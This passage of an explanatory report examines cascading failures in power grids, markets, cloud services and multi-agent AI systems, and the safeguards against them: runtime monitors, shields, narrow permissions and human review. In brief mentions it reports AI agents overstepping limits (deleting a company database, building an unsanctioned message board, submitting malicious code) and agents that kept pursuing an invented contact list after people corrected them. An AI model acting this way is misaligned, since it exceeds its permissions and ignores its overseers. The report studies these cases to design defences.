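where M is the total number of failures. For θ = 2, this gives:

| λ | Expected total | Chance of 100 or more failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | about 1 in 4 billion |
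| 0.9 | 20 | 4% |
| 0.98 | 100 | 13% |

The last column uses the formula for the chance of exactly r failures,

P(M = r) = θ(θ + rλ)^(r−1) e^(−θ−rλ) / r!,

which assumes that failures cause others independently and that their numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of rare events. At λ = 0.98 the average is 100, but about 87% of cascades are smaller than that. A few enormous ones pull the average up.

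Large cascades become far more common near λ = 1 because each round is then almost as big as the one before. At λ = 0.5, the rounds halve on average, so reaching 100 failures takes a long run of bad luck. For large r, the probability is roughly proportional to

r^(−3/2) · (λe^(1−λ))^r.

At λ = 0.5, the term in the second bracket is 0.82, which becomes tiny when raised to a high power. At λ = 1, the term is exactly 1, so only the slow decline of r^(−3/2) remains. If a cascade starts from a single failure, 100 failures are about 44,000 times less likely than 50 at λ = 0.5, but only 2.8 times less likely at λ = 1.

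At λ = 1, a cascade ten times larger than another is about 32 times rarer. If it costs ten times as much, it contributes almost a third as much to the expected loss as the smaller one, so planners can't treat it as negligible. If costs rise faster than the 3/2 power of the number of failures, the biggest cascades contribute more than the small ones.

Dobson and colleagues cite 15 years of North American data in which large blackouts were much more common than they would be if frequency fell exponentially with size. The data roughly fit a power law with an exponent between −1 and −2, a range that includes the model's prediction of −3/2. This supports the model but doesn't prove it, since other processes can produce similar distributions.

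In the model, λ also depends on load. Suppose 1,000 lines carry loads spread evenly between zero and their limits, and each failure adds 0.05% of the limit to every other line. Each failure then overloads 0.5 other lines on average, so λ = 0.5. If the lines run closer to their limits, λ rises. Operators can keep λ below 1 by carrying less power, but this costs money every day to prevent a rare event.

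Measuring only one kind of failure can make a system look safer than it is. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) used data from a simulated grid to count failed lines, lost customer load, and isolated parts of the grid. The system was closer to the critical point when the estimate included how the three affect each other.

### Networks that depend on each other

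Power stations need communications to coordinate them, and communications equipment needs power. Buldyrev and colleagues modelled this dependence in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009; published in *Nature* in 2010), using two networks in which each node depends on a node in the other. When some power nodes fail, their partners in the communications network fail too. That may cut off other communications nodes, whose partners in the power network then fail. The cascade continues until no more nodes fail.

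A node survives only if it stays connected to the main part of its own network and its partner does the same. In large networks with randomly placed links, the share P of nodes that still work at the end satisfies

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²,

where p is the share of nodes that survive the initial failure and k is the average number of links per node. For a single network, the bracket isn't squared. With k = 4, the solutions are:

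| Nodes lost at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually, but the dependent pair loses everything between 38% and 40%, so its performance just before the collapse gives little warning. The paper also reports that uneven networks, in which a few nodes have very many links, resist random failures better than even ones when they stand alone, but are more vulnerable when they depend on each other.

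These results assume that every node fails as soon as its partner does. Real communications sites often have batteries, which weaken the dependence for a few hours. In this example, the collapse also requires losing more than a third of one network at the start, which would already be a disaster.

A more basic objection is that the model considers only which nodes are connected. Electricity divides among all available paths according to physical laws, and lines fail from overload as well as isolation. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines and Cotilla-Sanchez (2010) compared connection-only measures with blackout sizes from a model of cascading failure. The two correlated only mildly for individual results, and they conclude that relying on connections alone "can be misleading". *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally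 in an Influence Graph* (2015) proposes mapping which outages tend to follow which, because this map differs from the map of the wires.

Connections between networks can also reduce risk. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) models networks that pass excess load to each other. In this model, a few connections suppressed the largest cascades, but too many made them worse. These connections transfer load, whereas Buldyrev's links represent one network's dependence on another. A single cable may do both, allowing a neighbouring grid to absorb excess load while making a control room dependent on that grid for power.

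### What an autonomous controller changes

Fast action can stop a cascade early. In the three-line example, line B fails because it has to carry 90 MW. If a controller disconnects 10 MW of customers as soon as line A fails, B and C carry 85 MW each and stay on. In the branching model, this cuts the number of further failures from two to zero. A person might need several minutes to work out the same response. In *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, Motter found that deliberately removing more nodes or links right after the first failure can greatly reduce the final damage.

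A fast controller can do harm just as quickly if its domain model is wrong. Suppose a faulty sensor makes it disconnect line C while the city is using 180 MW. Lines A and B then carry 90 MW each, B switches off, and A fails under the full load. Dobson and colleagues count mistakes by protection and control systems as failures, so such a controller can raise both θ and λ.

Installing the same controller at many sites adds another risk. Suppose 1,000 sites each have a 0.2% chance of responding wrongly to a disturbance, so θ is 2. If the errors are independent, more than six sites will rarely respond wrongly to the same disturbance. If all the sites share one fault, one disturbance in 500 will cause 1,000 wrong responses at once. In a large enough system, about 1,000 more failures would follow even with λ at 0.5. Keeping λ low does little to protect against a fault that every site shares.

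Buying from several suppliers helps less than one might expect, at least with language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, although leaked answers in the training data may explain part of this. Within one model, the overlap can be extreme. For N agents whose errors have an average correlation ρ, the number of independent agents that would be equally informative is about

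N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68, which makes ten agents worth only 1.4 independent forecasters.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that more reliable agents make fewer mistakes that could spread. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models also tend to make more similar errors, even when they come from different companies. Better models could therefore make local failures rarer while increasing the share that occurs at every site. This evidence comes from language models answering questions, and errors might be less correlated among controllers that read different local sensors.

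Controllers that choose their own actions also make failures harder to prepare for. Engineers usually study the most likely sequences of failures and guard against them, but a goal-directed controller may do something outside these sequences. A language model's abilities are also so uneven that people often can't tell where it will go wrong. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that such an agent can seem competent and then make an unexpected error, which other agents typically accept without question. Agents can also create links that nobody designed, which Perrow would call interactive complexity. OpenAI's agents did this with their unsanctioned message board.

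### Cascades among AI agents

Several teams have given software agents false information and measured how far it spreads. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen language models in six kinds of team, on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average when every agent that received the shared input got the same false information, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent did.

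Even teams built on the most accurate model lost 21 to 33 points when the false information was shared. The size of the loss also depended on how the agents were arranged. With the 14-billion-parameter model, a team whose agents were linked in a mesh fell from 38% to 8%, while a team with rounds of feedback fell from 34% to 28%.

Yu and colleagues also measured how each agent responded to errors in its input, and combined the responses along the links between agents. The calculation is a matrix version of Dobson's series, except that it stops when the team finishes its work. Its predictions of which conditions would be most affected had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the results, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the links. When the researchers disabled one agent, an adapted version of the method identified it 77% of the time, while comparing each agent's output with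 its normal output identified it 43% of the time.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a single false claim, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, through six popular agent frameworks. In five of them, it reached every agent, even in some teams with a designated reviewer. In the two frameworks where a central agent directs the others, the notice reached every agent when it started with the central agent, but only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other when it started with an ordinary worker.

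They also derive a condition for early growth that resembles λ > 1:

βρ(A) > δ.

Here β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim from a neighbour, ρ(A) measures how much the pattern of links multiplies exposure, and δ is the rate at which agents drop the claim. In the fitted models, δ was between 0 and 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the claim. However, the researchers had put the notice in the first agent's instructions, which language models are trained to follow. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of how far an accepted error can spread than of how often agents accept one.

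A central agent can also stop errors from spreading. In older experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) found that faulty agents reduced performance by 5.5% in teams with a supervisor, 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in chains. This is compatible with the result of Xie and colleagues, because a supervisor that compares several workers' answers can catch one worker's mistake, but no agent above the supervisor catches the supervisor's mistakes. A control centre that directs many local controllers has the same weakness.

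*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The researchers report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams that combined their agents' work without checking it, and 4.4-fold in teams with a central coordinator, but these figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures caused.

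Teams sometimes did much better than one agent. On financial analysis, centrally coordinated teams scored 0.631 on average and a single agent 0.349. But on a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the last, unchecked teams scored 0.170 and a single agent 0.568. Running infrastructure involves both kinds of work, such as comparing reports from many substations and restoring power in the right order.

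None of these agents controlled physical equipment, where overloads can spread even if no agent passes on a false claim. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies a branching model to fleets of AI agents in finance and finds that dividing a fleet into separate segments lowers the rate of spread, but the result is theoretical. The most useful experimental finding for a control room may be the difference Yu and colleagues measured between shared and local errors. If the difference they found with quiz questions also holds for grids, a wrong reading sent to every controller would be much more dangerous than one controller's mistake, and engineers should check shared data feeds especially carefully.

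## Infrastructure failures in which automation took part

Automation much simpler than those AI agents has taken part in several large cascading failures. Official investigators and Amazon's engineers have reconstructed four, in two power grids, a stock market and a cloud computing service. In all four, the automation followed rules that people had written, and neither the investigators nor the engineers blamed a learned system.

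### North America, August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, an estimated 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power. Some parts of the US had no power for two days, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003), and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

The trouble began in northern Ohio, in the area run by the utility FirstEnergy. Grid operators follow a rule called N-1, which requires the system to withstand the loss of any single line or generator without a cascade. To apply the rule, they have to know which lines are working. The Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, describes how two control rooms lost track of this on the same afternoon.

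MISO, the organisation that coordinated reliability across the region, used a program called a state estimator to calculate voltages and power flows from measurements and a model of the network. At about 12:15 the results stopped fitting the measurements because a line was out of service and the model still included it. An analyst switched off the program's automatic schedule, corrected the problem, and went to lunch without switching the schedule back on.

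By the time someone noticed, at about 14:40, another line had failed, and the model did not reflect the failure. A MISO operator mistakenly said this line was working, so an engineer kept trying to fit the measurements to a model that still included it. The state estimator returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade. The second line's failure did not significantly affect the flow of electricity through FirstEnergy's area, and it contributed to the blackout only by keeping the state estimator from working.

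The alarm software in FirstEnergy's own control room stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an alarm. The server running it failed at 14:41, and a backup server took over all its programs, including the stalled one. The backup failed 13 minutes later from the same fault, like the second computer on the Ariane 5 rocket. Technicians restarted the main server and believed they had fixed the problem, but they didn't check with the operators whether the alarms were working.

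The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. FirstEnergy's computers were still collecting correct measurements and sending them to neighbouring organisations. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility phoned to report that a line had briefly switched off, but the FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for this event and dismissed the report.

Over the next hour and a half, three major lines failed:

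| Time | Line | Load when it failed, as a share of its emergency limit |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton | 93% |

Each line failed because it touched a tree that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall, not because it was overloaded. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. When the second line failed, a crew was clearing trees three spans away.

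The loss of a fourth line, Sammis–Star, at 16:05:57 started a cascade that people could no longer stop. It spread partly because of relays, the devices that disconnect a line when they detect a short circuit. A severe overload produces the same high current and low voltage as a short circuit, and these relays couldn't distinguish the two. Many of them also responded to trouble well beyond their own line. The relays disconnected lines that had no fault, which overloaded others. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units had shut down.

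The disturbance weakened with distance, and denser high-voltage networks to the south and west absorbed it. Once the northeast separated from the rest of the eastern grid, power could no longer surge across the boundary. Most of New England kept its power because its generation and demand came back into balance. Québec was almost unaffected because its links to neighbouring grids use direct current, which transmits such disturbances less readily. Those links also can't immediately supply extra power when a neighbouring grid loses a generator.

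*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the North American body that sets reliability standards, blames decisions by people and organisations and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. This is a fair judgement of responsibility, since FirstEnergy had neglected tree trimming and had nothing to warn operators that the alarm system had failed. But the software failure also deprived operators of time they could have used. An hour passed between the first of the three line failures and the start of the cascade, and the Task Force concludes that operators needed to act from the beginning of that hour.

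### The Flash Crash, May 2010

On 6 May 2010, major US share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. These figures come from the official summary, reprinted in the Can Turtles Fly blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, traced the rapid fall to an automated sale.

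The seller was Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund company that wanted to hedge its shareholdings by selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. It used a program to sell them, though it could have sold them as a single block or traded them by hand, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains. The program's target was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the regulators' report quoted in Mother Jones (2010).

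The program's goal was underspecified. The company presumably cared about the price it received, but the program would keep selling however far the price fell. Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash* cites a New York Times report that the program finished in about 20 minutes, while a sale of that size would usually take five hours.

A volume target makes the program sell slowly when few others are trading, but it is an unreliable safeguard because high volume doesn't always mean that there are many willing buyers. High-speed trading firms bought contracts and quickly sold them to one another, and every resale added to the volume.

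A simple model shows how this can speed up the selling. Suppose other people trade 20,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute, counting the original sale. If s is the number it sells per minute, its rate settles where

s = 0.09 × (20,000 + ms), so s = 1,800 / (1 − 0.09m).

If nobody resells the contracts, m is 1 and the program sells about 2,000 a minute. If m is 8, it sells about 6,400 a minute, although nobody new wants to own the contracts. Above m = 11.1, the rate grows each minute until the program has nothing left to sell. This is the same kind of threshold as λ = 1 in the branching model.

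The fall spread to shares through arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it, or its equivalent, where it costs more. As futures became cheaper than the matching shares, traders bought futures and sold shares. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, describes widespread disruption within minutes. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 990 points.

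An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover when trading resumed. The program kept selling during the recovery. The pause was long enough for buyers to return, though it would have been too short to help in a market of human traders.

People still disagree about how much the sale explains. Chilton himself said that there was "no one culprit", because bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the market and buyers were already scarce. The exchange's owner, CME Group, objected that the sale made up only 1.3% of that day's volume in the contracts, and less than 9% while the program was running. The second figure is weak evidence, because the program was designed to stay near that share. Much of the remaining volume was firms trading the same contracts back and forth, so the program could account for a much larger share of the net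 selling.

In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. They said his orders had contributed to the crash, and in 2016 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to spoofing, the offence of placing such orders. But he had traded in a similar way on many other days without a crash. Both he and Waddell & Reed may have pushed down a market that was already close to crashing, but nobody can test this by rerunning the afternoon without one of them. Whoever started the fall, the goal of Waddell & Reed's program was flawed because it set no price at which to stop selling.

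### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Two months before the Kiro incident, a much larger outage affected Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia for about fourteen and a half hours, from late on 19 October until the following afternoon. The account below follows Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The company has an interest in how the outage is perceived, but the summary includes many unflattering details.

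DynamoDB is a database service on which many of Amazon's other services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. Because the set of available machines changes constantly, Amazon automated the DNS updates. A component called the Planner regularly produces a plan specifying which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that if one fails, the others can continue.

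Two of these copies interfered with each other:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in effect, and began to apply it. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. It had checked only once, at the start, and by now the result was out of date.
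4. The second Enactor's clean-up process deleted old plans, including the one that the first had just put into effect.

This left the main address with no machines behind it. It also left the records inconsistent, which kept any Enactor from applying a new plan, so engineers had to repair the records by hand.

The Enactor's check was correct when it was made but out of date by the time the Enactor acted on it. The clean-up process relied on the similarly mistaken assumption that a very old plan could not be in use. Both errors were in the domain model rather than the goal, since keeping the addresses current and removing old plans were sensible aims. The failure also illustrates Perrow's objection to safeguards, because the conflict could not have occurred with only one Enactor. However, a breakdown of that Enactor would have stopped all updates.

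The address was working again by 2:25 am, after 2 hours and 37 minutes. Most of the disruption came later, while other services were recovering. EC2, which rents virtual servers to customers, could not start new ones, although those already running kept working. The software that manages EC2's physical machines uses DynamoDB to renew a lease with each machine every few minutes, and many leases had expired during the fault.

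The software had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out before it could complete them, which created still more attempts. Suppose the software can handle 200 renewals a minute and each attempt expires after five minutes. In a queue of 10,000, only the first 1,000 attempts would finish in time. The rest would expire and have to rejoin the queue, and if the software spends time on expired attempts, it may never catch up. Amazon's engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the managing computers, and by 5:28 am every machine had a lease again.

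That recovery caused some new servers to start without a working connection, because a backlog of network settings had built up. Amazon's load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, test whether each server is healthy. These tests failed for new servers whose settings had not arrived and then passed again, so the software repeatedly removed equipment and put it back. The extra work slowed the tests and triggered an automatic failover, which took healthy equipment out of service. At 9:36 am engineers switched the failover off, and the connection errors stopped.

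Amazon's customer support site was designed to bypass a certain account-data system if that system failed to respond. During the outage, the system responded with invalid data, which the designers had not prepared for, and the site locked out legitimate users. The Ohio failure was different because people there had taken silence to mean that nothing was wrong.

Because Amazon's regions are separate, much of the damage stayed in Virginia. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them. But a defect made Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, depend on a user-identification service in Virginia, so some Redshift customers in every region temporarily could not run queries. After the outage, Amazon disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault.

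### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 left more than 50 million people without power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. A panel of 49 experts investigated it for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes it as Europe's first blackout caused by excessive voltage.

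Voltage depends partly on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. If nothing absorbs surplus reactive power, voltage rises. Power stations can absorb some of it, and so can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect to the grid for this purpose. Lines that carry little power also tend to raise the voltage.

In the half hour before the collapse, power flows in the grid oscillated twice. Operators in Spain and France stopped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain. These measures also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage, although it was still within the permitted range at that point.

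Many wind and solar plants then made the rise worse. Under Spanish rules, they absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. Suppose a solar plant produces 100 MW and absorbs 20 megavars, the unit of reactive power. If its output falls to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 megavars, even if the voltage is already too high. Shortly after 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and plants began to disconnect within a minute:

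| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. The plants disconnected to protect their equipment, but some were set to do so at voltages they were supposed to tolerate. Even correct settings left very little margin, because Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main grid and some plants had to stay connected only up to that level.

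The emergency plans worked as designed but did not help. They were meant for a shortage of power, so they disconnected customers, which reduces the load on the lines and tends to raise the voltage. The separation from France protected the rest of Europe from significant disturbance, but the cascade continued inside Spain and Portugal until both grids collapsed.

Slow manual control also contributed. Operators had disconnected some shunt reactors earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage dip, and they had to reconnect them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to add the rest. According to pv magazine, operators also had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were providing. The panel recommends switching the reactors automatically, whereas Amazon responded to its outage by turning automation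 off. Both responses make sense because the Spanish operators had only seconds to act, while Amazon's engineers had hours to work by hand.

Public argument has centred on renewable energy. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* reports that ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, blamed voltage control rather than renewables. He is right that wind and solar plants need not behave this way, because the fixed ratio was a regulatory choice. Several conventional power stations also provided less voltage support than the rules required. The panel's simulations suggest that adding heavy spinning generators, which slow changes in frequency, would not have kept the Spanish and Portuguese grids synchronised with the rest of Europe. More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica,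 denies wrongdoing.

### Which kind of failure each one was

The selling program's goal was at fault because it did not include price. Even with perfect figures for trading volume, the program could still have sold into a collapsing market.

The actions in Ohio and Virginia would have been harmless if they had been based on accurate information. FirstEnergy's operators would have been right to leave the grid alone if all its lines had been working. An Enactor does no harm when it applies the newest plan. A fresh check just before acting could have helped in both cases, but a better statement of the goal would not have.

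The Iberian blackout comes closest to a failure of coupling alone. The voltage at many plants really was too high, and it was reasonable for each one to disconnect to protect itself, but the combined effect on the grid caused the blackout. Some plants also had the wrong settings, and the emergency plans assumed a different kind of crisis.

The time people had to act also varied widely. FirstEnergy's operators had an hour but lacked the information to use it, a problem that better displays and alarms would address. In Spain, only 24 seconds passed between the first major disconnection and the loss of the lines to France, so even an operator who understood everything could have done little by hand. Failures that fast call for automatic control or a larger safety margin set up beforehand.

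### Advice and direct control

MISO's state estimator was only advisory, and its failure did harm by leaving people without a warning. The relays and the Enactors acted directly, so nobody could question a wrong decision before it took effect. Learned systems can fill either role, and one can move from advising to acting. In 2018 Google announced that a learned system that had recommended cooling settings to its data centre staff now adjusted the cooling itself. Operators could still take back control, and local controllers checked the system's instructions against safety limits.

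Replacing the older automation with a learned system would not necessarily have prevented these failures. A more capable state estimator would still have needed accurate data on which lines were working. A relay trained on ordinary short circuits might have misclassified overloads as short circuits, as the old relays did, because large cascades are too rare to provide many training examples. Engineers could add simulated cascades to the training data, but they are unlikely to simulate a failure they haven't thought of, and the blackout that ENTSO-E's panel was investigating was of a kind Europe had never had.

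## Limiting the damage from outside the planner

Engineers can't list every way a planner might go wrong, but they can often list a few outcomes that must never happen, such as a robot driving into a person. They can then guard against those outcomes with equipment or rules that are separate from the planner. Unlike penalties for side effects, these safeguards can work even when the planner wrongly predicts the effects of its actions.

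### A simple controller that can take over

Runtime assurance means adding a simple, verified monitor that overrides a complex controller when it nears an unsafe state. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, credit a design called Simplex with pioneering this idea. It has three parts:

- A complex controller does the job as well as it can. It may be a learned model that nobody can fully check.
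- A simple controller does one thing, such as braking, and engineers can verify that it does it correctly.
- A switching rule gives control to the simple controller while there is still time for it to keep the machine safe.

Suppose a delivery robot has a top speed of 2 m/s. Its brakes take 0.2 seconds to engage and then slow it by 1 m/s every second. With v for speed, t for the delay and a for the deceleration, its stopping distance is

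vt + v²/(2a) = 2 × 0.2 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 2.4 m.

If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 m before the next check. The rule must therefore apply the brakes whenever an obstacle is less than 2.6 m ahead. At 2.7 m the complex controller can continue, because at the next check the robot will still have room to stop.

The rule uses only distance, so it works even if the planner has misidentified the obstacle. Uber's software misidentified the pedestrian in Tempe, and Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, a safeguard of roughly this kind.

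However, the monitor has its own small domain model, which can also be wrong. On a wet floor, the brakes might slow the robot by only 0.5 m/s every second, so it would need 4.4 m to stop. If it started braking at 2.6 m, it would still be moving at about 1.3 m/s when it reached the obstacle. The designers could make the monitor assume that the floor is always wet and brake at 4.6 m, but the robot would then keep stopping in ordinary corridors. They could instead limit its speed to just under 1.5 m/s, which would make each trip about a third longer. Neither change would be enough if the obstacle were a person walking towards the robot.

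### Shields and what a proof covers

A shield checks each of a planner's proposed actions against a formal rule and blocks any that would break it. Weld and Etzioni's planner applied such rules to its own plans. A shield works from outside, so it can also supervise a planner that nobody can inspect, as long as the shield can predict what each action will do.

A shield also has to look ahead. Suppose a robot must never stop in a fire corridor, crossing the corridor uses 4% of its battery, and it has 3% left. Entering the corridor doesn't break the rule, but once inside, the robot can't avoid breaking it. Like the planner that Sifakis describes, the shield therefore has to keep the robot in states from which it can still obey the rule.

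Engineers can sometimes use formal verification to prove that a monitor or shield always enforces its rule. If their model of the system is small enough, a program can check every state the system could reach, including those that no test would have covered. But the proof covers only the stated property, and it holds only if the model is accurate. Even if engineers prove that the braking rule prevents collisions with stationary objects on a dry floor, the robot could still hit something on a wet one.

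The property may also be weaker than it sounds. Qin and colleagues prove that no request can reach their robot's controls without passing two checks, assuming there is no other route to the controls. The property held throughout their simulated tests, but 17 of 507 unauthorised requests still got through because the checks approved them.

### Supervising a robot while it acts

In the system that Qin and colleagues propose, the planner can only request named skills, such as grasping an object, and never controls the robot directly. Separate software allows each request, modifies it, refuses it or refers it to a person. It might modify a request by lowering the robot's speed if people are nearby, for example. The software then monitors the action and can pause it, stop it or try to return the robot to a safe state.

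The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm with a wheeled base. They made some requests unauthorised and introduced problems during other actions, such as excessive force or a person coming too close. Two of the systems they compared imitate AutoRT and RoboGuard, earlier designs that screen a robot's tasks or plans before it starts.

| System | Unauthorised requests blocked | Violations detected during an action | Violations that continued unsafely | Recovery from failures |
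|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules, checked beforehand | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT style | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard style | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Full supervision | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

Screening beforehand worked as well as full supervision at blocking unauthorised requests. Systems with only this screening detected nothing afterwards because they have no monitor.

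The researchers set the chance of detection in advance, at between 30% and 90% depending on the surroundings, with an average of 60%, so the 61.3% doesn't measure how well a real monitor would perform. When they set the chance to 100%, the system detected 96.4% of violations and none continued unsafely. The experiment therefore shows how much a good monitor would help, but not whether anyone can build one.

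The lowest detection rate, 24.8%, was for people coming too close. The supervisor itself had a wrong domain model. It looked for this hazard only in the setting that people were supposed to share with the robot, so it would have ignored someone who wandered into a robot-only area.

Supervising a robot by named skill is less useful when a learned action model chooses the movements, because the robot could still block the fire exit while carrying out an approved request to move the pallet. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with models that turn camera images directly into movement, and suggest limiting the arm's speed or working area instead.

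### Breaking the chain after a bad decision

If a planner chooses a harmful action and no monitor stops it, other measures can still limit the damage:

| Measure | Link it breaks | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | From choosing an action to being able to do it | A token limited to domain settings could not have deleted PocketOS's database | The agent misuses a permission it needs for the job |
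| Reversible actions | From an action to a permanent change | Railway's 48-hour delay before it deletes a volume | The service is down until someone reverses the action |
| Separate backups | From losing the original to losing everything | A copy that the agent's credentials can't reach | Data added since the last backup is lost |
| Staged rollout | From a fault in one machine to the same fault in all | Updating ten taxis before the other 990 | The trial never meets the conditions that trigger the fault |
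| Circuit breakers | From one failure to the next | The five-second trading pause in the Flash Crash | The breaker trips wrongly and starts a cascade |

Permissions tend to spread when agents give work to other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that an agent pass on only the permissions a subtask needs, and that software recheck those permissions at each sensitive action. A single check at the start can be out of date by the time an agent acts, as happened with Amazon's Enactor. Stopping an agent should also stop any agents it has launched, which might otherwise keep running unnoticed.

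Physical actions are harder to reverse than changes to files. In the tests by Qin and colleagues, attempts to return the robot to a safe state succeeded only 53.3% of the time, partly because some skills had no way to reverse their effects.

Staged rollout is good at finding faults that appear in one machine at a time. Suppose a fault has a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing in each robot each day. A 30-day trial with 100 robots has a 95% chance of finding it. But if the fault appears only during a citywide power cut, which happens on one day in 1,000, the same trial has only a 3% chance of finding it. Adding more robots doesn't make a power cut during the trial any more likely, so the developers have to simulate one.

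### When a person has to approve

A person can sometimes catch a problem that every automatic check has missed. The open-source maintainer in AISI's tests, for example, refused an agent's malicious code. But this was a single request to someone who knew the project well.

Reviewers do much worse when there are many requests. Suppose a proper check takes two minutes and a reviewer has six hours a day, enough for 180 requests. If the agents send 1,800, the reviewer has 12 seconds for each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that reviewers in these conditions tend to trust the system's output, start approving requests by reflex, and may eventually lose the skills they need to judge them. This can go on for a long time before a serious error gets through, so a clean record is weak evidence that the reviews work.

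An organisation can test its reviewers by adding known errors to the queue. If reviewers catch 19 out of 20 with plenty of time but only 8 out of 20 under their normal workload, they need a lighter workload more than training. The organisation can then limit how many requests each reviewer gets and slow the agents down when the queue is full.

Another solution is to let low-risk, reversible actions through automatically. If nine out of ten requests qualify, the reviewer is back to 180 a day. But this works only if the software sorts the requests correctly. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy will describe deleting it as low-risk, so the rule should depend on the command and what it affects, not on the agent's description.

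Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent, because telling it about a mistake may not be enough. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recounts how four software agents were organising an event in 2025 when one invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with the list's name, and the agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real, until someone ended the search.

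No approval step can help when a failure spreads within seconds, as the Spanish blackout did. In tests by Qin and colleagues, the software blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval. But the simulation granted approvals at random, so the tests don't show how good people's decisions would be, even when they have time.

### Bounded autonomy in critical infrastructure

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose that operators of power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure choose how much autonomy to allow for each kind of decision. They describe four modes:

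| Mode | What people do | Where it fits |
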